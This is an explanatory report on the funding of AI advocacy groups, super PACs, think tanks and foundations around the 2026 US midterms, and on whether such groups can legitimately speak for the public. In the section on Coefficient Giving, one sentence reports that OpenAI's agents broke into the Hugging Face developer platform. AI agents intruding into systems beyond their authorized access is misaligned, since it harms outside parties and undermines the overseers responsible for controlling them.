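# Who funds AI advocacy groups, and whether they can speak for the public

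## What an advocacy group claims when it speaks for the public

Advocacy groups try to shape laws and public opinion without running candidates. Many have taken up artificial intelligence in the past few years, some seeking stricter rules for AI companies and others seeking fewer. Many of these groups say they speak for people well beyond their own staff. The Pro-Human AI Coalition's website, for example, opens with "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition."

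More than 50 organizations belong to the coalition, according to the press release that announced it in September, Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Five make up its steering committee: Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal; Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar; the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI; Project Liberty, founded by the businessman Frank McCourt; and Ergo Impact, whose co-founder Max Henderson also helped to found the coalition. This membership doesn't establish what connects the five organizations to the eight billion people in the slogan, though the coalition may still be right about AI.

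Groups on the other side make similar claims. Build American AI, which wants a single federal AI policy instead of separate state laws, says more than 500,000 people have signed up as its "grassroots advocates" (Axios, *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters*, 2026). The group is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

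Here, a group's "constituency" means the people it says it speaks for, and its "representative standing" means its entitlement to be heard as speaking for them and not only for itself. Both groups want that standing, and both seem to get most of their money from outside their constituencies.

### The groups and their funders

Trade associations are the easiest to understand. Companies pay dues, and the association speaks for them. The members of NetChoice, an American trade association, have included Google, Meta and Amazon. It is expected to defend technology firms, but a claim to speak for the people who use their products would need more support.

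A company-funded nonprofit takes its money from one or a few companies, or from their executives and investors, but it usually carries the name of a cause. Build American AI fits here. It had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. So does Public First Action, which favors stronger AI rules and describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech". Its only disclosed donor when Transformer wrote about it in early 2026 was Anthropic, itself a very large technology company. (Transformer has a side too, in a sense: its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has had money from safety-minded funders, the Future of Life Institute among them.)

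Other nonprofits depend on grants from foundations. Ten American foundations have pledged $500 million over five years to groups working on AI through a joint fund, Humanity AI, which the MacArthur Foundation announced in *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. One of the first recipients was the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose research includes how workers could steer the development of AI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies set up the Partnership in 2016, so a single organization can receive money from both companies and foundations.

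Political committees raise money to elect or defeat candidates. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political committees and allied nonprofits ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes spending both for and against stricter AI laws. The Center itself campaigns for tighter rules on election money.

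The remaining groups have members, who usually pay a fee to join and can usually vote out the leaders. Labor unions are the clearest case. The American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA, the union of American screen actors and broadcasters, both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI. Their logos appear in the same grid as those of PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, at about the same size, although a union's endorsement comes from officers who answer to members and a think tank's comes from its staff or board. Joint letters also mix groups this way. The signers of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the National Association of Voice Actors, the Consumer Federation of America, the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress and the free-market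 group Americans for Prosperity. A long list of signers is good evidence of broad agreement among organizations, but readers have to check each group separately to find out how many people support it.

### Legal forms, and the words for hidden sponsors

American law classifies these groups by what they may do with their money, not by whom they represent. Two of the usual labels are paragraph numbers in the federal tax code.

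| Form | Lobbying | Election work | Must it name its donors publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3), a charity | Limited | None for or against candidates | Generally no |
| 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit | Unlimited | Some, if it is not the main activity | Generally no |
| Super PAC, a political committee | Not its purpose | Unlimited, if independent of candidates | Yes |

Most trade associations are organized under section 501(c)(6), which also lets them lobby freely without publicly disclosing their funders. A political operation can include more than one of these types of organization, and often a super PAC and a 501(c)(4) work together.

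Dark money is political spending whose original donors the public cannot see. Campaign Legal Center uses the term only for election spending, but journalists use it more broadly. Axios, in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), applied it to Build American AI, a nonprofit that planned advertisements about legislation, because nonprofits of that kind don't have to disclose their donors. The same article named Leading the Future as the group's parent organization. So people can know roughly which side a group funded by dark money is on.

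A front group, by contrast, appears independent but does not clearly disclose the sponsor that created, funds or directs it. Astroturfing means presenting a sponsored campaign as the spontaneous action of ordinary people. The word plays on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and is usually credited to the US senator Lloyd Bentsen, who used it in 1985 for a heap of letters that he thought the insurance industry had generated. The people in an astroturf campaign may be real and may even believe what they sign, but the campaign is deceptive about how they came to act.

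### Argument, testimony and representation

Suppose a nonprofit tells a state legislature that a bill on chatbots would hurt small companies. It might support this argument with an estimate of how many hours of legal work each company would need and the price per hour. The legislators' staff can check the estimate line by line, and its accuracy doesn't depend on who paid for it. But funders choose which questions to pay for, and a company that dislikes the bill is unlikely to commission a study of its benefits. Someone who learns that OpenAI or Anthropic paid for the estimate should still read it, but has reason to look for what it leaves out.

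The nonprofit might also bring an engineer, who says from experience that no small company could meet the bill's deadline for safety tests. This is expert testimony, which legislators mostly cannot check, so they have to rely on the engineer's competence and honesty. Funding matters much more here, because someone whose salary depends on a company has a motive to slant the answer in its favor, perhaps without noticing. Legislators can reasonably discount what such a witness says, or ask someone with no stake in the bill. They can also give extra weight to anything the witness says against the employer's interest. If the engineer hands over the test records, much of the testimony becomes an argument that legislators can check, and they have less reason to discount it.

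Suppose a nonprofit says that it speaks for small-business owners and that they oppose a bill. A poll could check whether they oppose it, but a polling firm that finds 70% of owners against a bill does not become their representative. The nonprofit wants legislators to negotiate with it and to treat its consent to a compromise as the owners' consent. For that, the owners need some way to direct the nonprofit, or at least to correct it. Money from elsewhere can weaken this accountability even if everything the group says is true. A funder and the owners may want the same thing this year but different things next year, when a compromise is being negotiated, and whom the group answers to then matters a great deal. Dues paid by the owners themselves can strengthen the group's accountability to them.

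Groups differ in how far they claim to speak for the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes its work as policy advocacy "in the public interest". That is a claim about results, which the group can defend by arguing that its policies would benefit the public, without showing that the public chose them. Ekō, a campaigning organization, claims more on its web page *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which gathers individual signatures for the declaration. It says the signatures are meant to give lawmakers "a political mandate", which has to come from somebody. The signers do endorse a fixed text, which is a stronger basis for a mandate than a mailing list, but their signatures don't cover other positions the sponsors may take later.

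### Authorization and accountability without elections

In an election, voters choose someone to act for them, which political theorists call authorization. Later they can demand an explanation from that person and refuse to reelect them, which is accountability. The public doesn't elect advocacy groups and can't vote them out. In 2000 *The Economist*, writing about the protests against the World Trade Organization, asked "Who elected Oxfam?", meaning the anti-poverty charity, and seems to have thought that the obvious answer, nobody, settled the matter.

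In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, the political theorist Laura Montanaro takes the title's question seriously. She points out that Martin Luther King Jr. represented Black Americans far beyond his own congregation, though no electorate had chosen him. She calls such people and groups self-appointed representatives. They can do things that elections do badly. Voters get one vote for a party's entire platform, and people outside a country's borders have no vote there, however much its decisions affect them.

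On her account, a group functions as a representative once it claims to represent others and the relevant decision-makers accept the claim, whether or not it has any right to do so. G8 leaders discussed debt relief with the singer Bono even though he admitted that the Africans he spoke for had not elected him. A senator who invites an AI nonprofit to a hearing to speak for parents gives it the same kind of position, even if hardly any parents have heard of it.

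Michael Saward, in *The representative claim*, criticized theorists of representation for focusing too much on legislatures. His alternative, which Jessica Nuske (2020) sets out in *Who gets to judge?*, breaks a claim into parts. A maker presents an audience with a subject who stands for an object, which relates to a referent. These terms are useful because they separate the object from the referent. In Nuske's example, a farm lobby presents someone as representing decent, hard-working farmers. That picture of farmers is the object. The referent is the actual farmers, some of whom are less hard-working and some of whom dislike the lobby's policy.

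Build American AI's director told Axios that leading the world in AI is "deeply appealing to the American public". The Pro-Human AI Coalition says a handful of corporations want to decide people's future for them. The first claim is about Americans, and the second is about a wider group that includes them. The two descriptions have little in common, and each leaves out many people.

Saward would let the constituents judge. In Nuske's summary, a claim gains legitimacy if a reasonable number of them continue not to object to it, in a society where they are free to object. She finds this too weak, because people can feel represented without being represented. The test is also hard to apply to AI groups, because most people have probably never heard of the organizations that speak in their name, so a legislator can infer very little from their silence.

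### The people affected and the people who pay

Montanaro requires more than silence from the people a group claims to represent. According to Nuske, Montanaro finds substitutes for elections in what those people do after the group makes its claim. They can authorize the group by joining it, donating to it, voting within it or praising it publicly, and they can hold it to account if they quit, stop paying or complain publicly.

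Not everyone a group talks about has the power to authorize it and hold it to account, so Montanaro distinguishes two constituencies. The affected constituency is the people whose interests a collective decision, such as a law on chatbots, affects or might affect. The authorizing constituency is the members, followers and donors who can authorize the group and demand accountability from it. The two are the same people in a bakers' association that admits only bakers, but they barely overlap in many advocacy groups. Montanaro's standard for democratic legitimacy is that the affected people should gain a political presence through the group's claim and should themselves be able to authorize the group and hold it to account.

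Donors usually have the strongest position in the authorizing constituency. Build American AI says its supporters do not give money. If 10,000 of them unsubscribed, its list of 500,000 would shrink by 2%, and the group could replace them by buying more of the advertisements that seem to have recruited most of the list. Losing Leading the Future's money would be a serious problem. Public First Action is in the same position with Anthropic, as is a nonprofit that speaks for workers but lives on foundation grants. Montanaro warns that a group's sense of obligation "might skew toward those who authorize them by their donations".

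Groups without dues-paying members may also speak for others. People with little money can rarely fund a lobby, so requiring dues would leave the public debate to those who can. Dues also don't prevent skew, which can arise without money from an outside company. Dara Strolovitch surveyed 286 American advocacy groups and found, in Nuske's account, that women's organizations gave more attention to issues affecting better-off women, such as affirmative action in higher education, than to welfare reform or even to issues that affected most women. Their leaders tended to describe the issues of the better-off as everyone's issues.

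There is also evidence that people care less about sanctions than Montanaro's theory suggests. In *How can non-elected representatives secure democratic representation?*, Karin Fossheim compared the views of unelected representatives, the people they represented and the officials who listened to them. All three groups mostly understood good representation as continuing contact, with explanation and discussion, between representatives and the people they represent. They did not think the power to punish was essential. By that measure, a foundation-funded group that meets laid-off illustrators every month and changes its position after hearing them has a better claim than a union that never asks its members about AI. But Fossheim's finding concerns what people regard as good representation, and it may hold best while the funder and the constituents want the same thing. If they disagree, the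 illustrators can argue with the group, but the foundation can decline to renew its grant.

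## How election money reaches campaigns about AI

Election spending is the easiest part of AI advocacy to follow, because super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces US campaign finance law. Each ad must also name the committee that paid for it. But that committee often gets its money from another group, so a voter who wants to know who paid has to trace the money back through the filings. Two large networks moved money this way in the 2026 midterms, one backed by industry and one by AI safety donors. Smaller committees were also active, some with quite different donors.

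### Leading the Future and its affiliates

Four people gave $75 million, almost all the money that Leading the Future has reported. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and again in February 2026. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a spending database by the technology critic Molly White, lists only small sums from other donors, such as $500,000 from SV Angel, the firm of the investor Ron Conway. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the committee took in nothing between July and September 2026, and that an aide said Conway regretted his donation.

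Leading the Future leaves the candidate ads to its affiliates, Think Big, which spends in Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends in Republican ones. It sent each affiliate $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Each got another $10 million between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

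The ads voters see may have nothing to do with AI. Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an article for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. A Think Big ad recommended Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA". Another ad, in Texas, called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". A viewer of the first ad who looked up Think Big would have to find the transfers from Leading the Future to learn the name of any large donor.

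Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, and Josh Vlasto, who helps run the new group, is also a Fairshake spokesman. Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto skeptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in a California primary. A network of this kind needs an affiliate for each party because it wants allies in both, and each party's voters respond to different praise. By Citation Needed's count, half of the Leading the Future network's spending supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats, and 22% opposed one Democrat, Alex Bores.

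Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), had about $50 million in cash when it announced a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. Most of that must have come from donors whose names are not public, because little of it can have come from Leading the Future's reported funds. The super PAC seems to have given the nonprofit $500,000 in 2025, as Transformer reported, rather than the $5 million reported by NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. The year-end report that Leading the Future (2026) filed with the FEC shows total spending of $11.0 million, of which $10 million went to Think Big and American Mission. That left about $1 million, too little for a $5 million gift.

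Build American AI also started a super PAC, Building the Future, which spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. The PAC had reported no donations by September 30, according to Transformer's tracker. Donors who gave in the last weeks of the campaign appear only in reports due on December 3, a month after the vote. At the start of December, the tracker's donor lists for this committee and the safety-backed ones still ended at September 30.

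### Meta and Innovation Council Action

Meta's own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, work mainly on state races. Spending on those races is generally reported in state filings, so federal totals miss much of it. The online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* counted $1.9 million in spending by Meta up to June 22, compared with $26.3 million by Leading the Future.

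Innovation Council Action is another 501(c)(4). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group has a scorecard for rating politicians and the backing of David Sacks, the investor who has advised President Trump on AI. A scorecard costs far less than television advertising, but it may still influence legislators who suspect that a bad score will lead to spending against them.

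### Public First Action and Anthropic's gifts

In the safety-backed network, a nonprofit called Public First Action funds three super PACs: Public First; Jobs and Democracy, for Democratic races; and Defending Our Values, for Republican ones. The nonprofit is a 501(c)(4) led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026. By the end of June, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, and Anthropic had given nothing further, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If the group's figure is accurate, at most a quarter of the money had come from Anthropic, and the group depended on the company less than its early donor record suggested. The public doesn't know who gave most of the rest. Anthropic's gifts had reached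 $40 million by early November, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute.

Most of the super PACs' money comes directly from the nonprofit Public First Action. Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.7 million by September 30, including $15.4 million from Public First Action and about $4 million from the Public First super PAC, according to Transformer's tracker. Public First Action also supplied $7.9 million of Defending Our Values' $8.4 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. The network also gives to outside committees. Hashim and Irwin reported that Public First gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress.

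*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its corporate gifts not go to elections, so it would be wrong to say that they paid for these ads. But the condition would reduce election spending only if Public First Action would otherwise have put some of Anthropic's money into races. If the group planned to spend $20 million on public education and $20 million on candidates, for example, a restricted gift that covered the education work would let it use all its unrestricted gifts for candidates.

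Gifts from Anthropic's staff carry no such condition and are easier to trace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May. Four colleagues gave between $250,000 and $999,900 each in June, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Transformer's tracker shows that the super PAC gave $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC on June 12. Voters then saw an ad from Jobs and Democracy PAC, whose name, like Think Big's, does not reveal its donors.

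Leading the Future is more open than the Public First network about who finances its candidate ads. Its main donors gave to a super PAC, which had to name them, while most of Public First's money passes through a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* made this criticism, which is somewhat more credible because Transformer's own backers include safety-minded funders. Both networks include a nonprofit with large undisclosed gifts.

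### Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together

Two newer super PACs also want stricter rules, but Gage puts them in a separate faction, which she calls AI populists. Their main complaint is about who controls AI, and they try to make the industry's money embarrassing for any candidate who benefits from it.

Guardrails Alliance draws on AI company employees and two educators' organizations, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. A group of OpenAI employees said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for it. Hashim and Irwin reported that by mid-October the committee had announced $1.65 million in new donations and spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Unlike the two big networks, the committee has a donor whose leaders answer to a large membership, the teachers' union, though those members may not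 have chosen the committee's targets and may not even know about them.

Tomorrow Together has closer ties to a party. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads it with Karthik Ganapathy, and Gage traces this faction's money partly to Democratic donors. It began in September and announced $4 million in spending against four House Republicans, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026). It later added $2.5 million in ads against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, 2026). All six targets were Republicans, so a donor who cared only mildly about AI might have given to help Democrats win Congress. Guardrails Alliance, by contrast, opposed at least one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California.

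### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for AI money in the midterms run from $72 million to more than $180 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Published total | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $180 million | September | Gifts by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits |
| More than $140 million | April | Money that Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised |
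| More than $80 million | June | Money that Public First Action said it had raised |
| $72.3 million | November | Reported independent spending by AI-focused super PACs |

The largest figure, Campaign Legal Center's, counts money when a donor gives it. The smallest, Gage's figure from Transformer's tracker, counts money when a super PAC spends it on independent expenditures, which are messages for or against a candidate produced without coordinating with any campaign. The first total includes a $12.5 million gift from Horowitz immediately, while the second includes it only as Think Big or American Mission buys ads. The Leading the Future network ended the election with more than $20 million unspent, which the second total excludes. The second total also excludes what nonprofits spend on staff, research and issue advertising.

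The two totals also count different donors. Gage's $72.3 million consists of $27.9 million from the industry-backed side and $44.4 million from safety-backed and populist committees, so it includes ads that unions and Democratic donors helped to buy. The Center counted only people and companies with a stake in AI. Filings and announcements can account for about $119 million of its total: about $76 million that the Leading the Future network received from outside donors, $40 million from Anthropic, and about $3 million from Anthropic's staff to the Public First super PAC. The remaining $60 million or so would have to come from other companies and committees, of which Meta is probably the largest.

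Some of the published numbers also contain mistakes. Citation Needed reports that the Leading the Future network raised $80.8 million, but this appears to count one $5 million transfer twice, as income for both Leading the Future and Think Big. Gage's figure of $27.9 million for the industry side looks too low, because Hashim and Irwin had counted $28.4 million three weeks earlier, in mid-October, and Citation Needed's figure in early December was $37.6 million. Replacing Gage's figure with Citation Needed's would bring the total for all AI-focused super PACs to about $82 million. The safety-backed and populist committees would still have outspent the industry-backed ones on candidates.

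Announcements are less reliable than filings. Leading the Future announced $140 million, almost twice what its super PACs had reported. Build American AI's undisclosed money may explain most of the difference, and pledges some of it. The network had said the Brockmans would give $50 million in all, but half of that never came.

### Both networks in the Bores race

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most advanced AI systems to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The law made him an obvious opponent for industry donors who wanted a single federal policy, and safety donors could not easily abandon him without discouraging other legislators.

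By March the two networks had spent $2.55 million between them. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that each had shared a poll suggesting its own ads were working, and that the polls contradicted each other. That spending then grew about eightfold. Think Big spent $8.2 million opposing Bores. Jobs and Democracy spent $13.2 million supporting him by Citation Needed's count in October, or $15.0 million by Transformer's in December. Sledge's total for both sides is $21.3 million, which matches the lower count and is more than 40% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

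Manhattan voters could therefore see ads against Bores paid for by Horowitz, whose money passed through Leading the Future to Think Big, and ads for Bores paid for by Amodei, whose money passed through Public First to Jobs and Democracy. By Transformer's count, Jobs and Democracy spent about four-fifths of its candidate money for the year on Bores. People who work for AI companies or invest in them paid for much of the argument that voters in the district heard. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the result is poor evidence of what those voters think about AI.

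### When an executive's gift counts as the company's

Brockman's $25 million is the hardest gift to classify. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity and that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has any insight into its operations. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company’s views," it wrote in June. The filings list the gifts under the couple's names, which supports only the claim that they were personal. Andreessen's and Horowitz's gifts are also listed under their personal names, but most people, including journalists, describe that $50 million as Andreessen Horowitz's.

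Obsolete, the newsletter of Garrison Lovely, a journalist critical of OpenAI, collects the evidence for a closer connection between OpenAI and Leading the Future. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped set up Leading the Future, and he and Brockman took part in the early talks with Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs. Brockman told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. Build American AI's director named OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter, but OpenAI denied this. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.

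Kasten is one observer, but his remark seems to me the kind of evidence that matters most here.

If congressional offices treat Leading the Future as speaking for OpenAI, it functions as OpenAI's representative in Montanaro's sense, even if OpenAI never authorized it to do so.

Other evidence favors OpenAI. Lehane says he is not involved in the super PAC's daily operations or decisions and has given it no feedback since it launched. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon said that the group and the company's policy staff have "entirely opposite views on certain issues". In May Brockman said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. All three have an interest in the answer, but Lovely's case rests on how the group began and who could stop it, not on any known instruction from OpenAI.

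OpenAI's employees evidently thought the gift reflected on them. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that some criticized it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of the company's post on political advocacy on June 1. Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company. The decision was his, but pressure over the company's reputation seems to have changed his mind.

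The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. The company gave its $40 million openly. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money, but he runs the company and his gift supports the same network, so it makes sense to consider the two gifts together. A gift from one of Anthropic's researchers is weaker evidence of what the company wants, because researchers don't set its lobbying policy. Trackers blur this difference. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, its tracker groups individual donors under their employers. By that method, OpenAI has donors on both sides, because Brockman gave to Leading the Future and other employees gave to its rivals.

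Brockman's gift should therefore not be counted as OpenAI's money, but it still bears on whether Leading the Future is independent of OpenAI's leadership. He helps run OpenAI, the group seeks rules that could benefit the company, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist helped set up the group. OpenAI could weaken the inference that the two are linked by publicly opposing Leading the Future on a particular bill or candidate, which would be more convincing than a general statement that nobody else speaks for OpenAI.

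## Who pays for AI advocacy between elections

Think tanks, watchdogs and news outlets need funding all year, unlike election committees, which can shut down after the vote. Many of those that work on AI depend on foundation grants, and some also take money from AI companies. Their funding is harder to trace than a super PAC's. A private foundation must list its grants in its US tax return, but the return often becomes public a year or more after the grant. The group that receives the money generally doesn't have to name the donor. For recent funding, readers depend on what funders and groups choose to publish.

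### Coefficient Giving and the other safety funders

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of work on AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient gave $400 million to this work in 2025. (The bulletin appears on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good.) Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, came next with $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave $35 million. By these estimates, Coefficient gave nearly three-quarters of the listed funders' total. The share is rough because the bulletin includes only Coefficient's public grants and counts some money twice when one funder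 gives to another.

Probably less than half of the $400 million went to technical research. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its technical AI safety grants at $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. Other grants support people who try to influence policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, got $11.5 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, which copies the funder's record. The Safe AI Forum got almost $1.2 million for AI policy work, according to Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum*. The funder's grant list, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $461,069 for Training for Good's running costs and its fellowship in EU technology policy.

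Coefficient pays for journalism too. It is the primary funder of Transformer, which runs the campaign finance tracker, as the outlet disclosed in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

Coefficient Giving's grants can also build organizations that nobody else seems ready to pay for. In November 2025, it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit it had helped to start. When OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face the following July, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyze the breach. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that this expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Berger has an interest in saying so, but governments have struggled to keep such specialists, and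 companies have little reason to pay for independent critics.

According to the bulletin's forecast, Coefficient's AI safety grants will reach $1 billion in 2026. Berger wrote more cautiously in March that AI giving might not grow dramatically this year. By September, though, Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion across all its causes, about twice its 2025 total, so $1 billion for AI safety is at least possible.

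### Foundations with broader aims

The Humanity AI pledge averages $100 million a year over five years, a quarter of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. The ten foundations behind it include MacArthur, Ford, Packard and Omidyar Network. They are more interested in jobs, education and democracy than in the danger of losing control of advanced AI. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* describes a similar pool in Europe, where 17 funders supported 60 organizations and 14 fellows. More than half of the organizations work on social or environmental justice.

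Some funders also campaign themselves. Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute both make grants to outside groups and help steer the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Most of the institute's wealth came from a single gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, donated cryptocurrency that the institute valued at about $665 million. A small group that takes a grant from either funder and then joins the coalition may sincerely agree with it, but its signature is weaker evidence of independent support than that of a group with no such grant.

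### Money from AI companies

Companies pay dues to trade associations, which often charge larger members more. Outsiders can rarely learn how much any one company pays. Google, for example, publishes a list of associations and policy groups it supports, but not how much it gives them.

Companies also pay for particular projects. The International Centre of Expertise in Montreal on Artificial Intelligence published *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report on making different countries' AI rules compatible, with funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The report discloses that the grant also covered three webinars, three op-eds and a workshop. Two of the project's ten advisers worked for Microsoft. Compatible rules would save money for any company that sells AI in many countries, so Google had a commercial reason to want this subject studied,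 though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a 26% stake in the company that was worth about $130 billion in January. In December 2025 the foundation announced $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to more than 200 nonprofits, an average of roughly $200,000 each, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). PICO California, a network of religious and community groups, was awarded $450,000 even though it belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition formed to challenge the company's plans to shed nonprofit control. PICO California's director said the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to every charity.

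The foundation's giving has grown quickly since then. According to the bulletin, it had made $130 million in grants by the middle of 2026 and planned to give $1 billion during the year, of which perhaps $250 million would go to AI safety. The case for counting this as OpenAI's money is stronger than it was for Greg Brockman's personal gifts to Leading the Future. In January the foundation and the company shared all but one of their directors, and an OpenAI co-founder runs the foundation's work on AI risks. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached oversight conditions to this arrangement, which may prevent some abuses, but a group that takes a grant is still taking money from people who run OpenAI.

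Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund, which would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its stock market debut in November. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which says it won't use the shares for lobbying or political giving. That promise seems to leave room for grants to think tanks that study policy without lobbying for it.

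Unions also take company money. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in AI, funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The sum is small compared with the union's income from dues, so the union could carry on without it.

### Regranting and fiscal sponsorship

A grant may pass through several organizations before it reaches the group that spends it. Moskovitz and Tuna put money into their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient's staff choose which grants to recommend, and Good Ventures often pays them. A think tank may therefore thank Coefficient on its website while tax records list Good Ventures as the funder.

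Regranting adds another step, in which an organization receives a grant and gives the money out again in smaller amounts. The Long-Term Future Fund did this for years, making more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each, before its team announced that it would close, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. A newer regranter, Lightcone Commons, started with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, so a researcher with a Lightcone grant could hardly say whose money it was.

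Regranting gives more people a say in what deserves support, and a fund with one or two specialists can judge a $40,000 application that a large foundation would never read. Some regranters are also very open. Manifund, which made 234 grants in 2025, publishes everything on its platform. But regranting can make a group's funding look more diverse than it is. If three regranters support a group and all three rely mainly on Moskovitz, a single decision by him could end all three grants.

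New projects often have no tax-exempt status, so they raise money through fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives donations for the project, keeps its accounts and usually takes a percentage as a fee. Commonly, the project is legally part of the sponsor. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy started this way, inside the research charity Rethink Priorities. Foundations that fund such a project name the sponsor as the recipient on their tax returns, and the sponsor's return combines the project's income with its other income. As a result, tax filings may not show a budget under the project's name.

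### How much comes from the largest funder

The amount of a donor's gift and the group's budget are seldom public for the same year, so the donor's share of the budget can be estimated only roughly, and only for a few groups.

| Group | Largest known funder | Share of income | Period | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Good Ventures | About 90% | Probably 2024 | Grant and income may be from different years |
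| Coefficient Giving | Good Ventures | About 80% | 2025 | Rounded totals of money directed |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | At most 25% | To June 2026 | Uses the group's own total |
| Future of Life Institute | Vitalik Buterin | Nearly all | 2021 | One exceptional year |
| Build American AI | Not public | Unknown | 2026 | Only about $500,000 has a known source |

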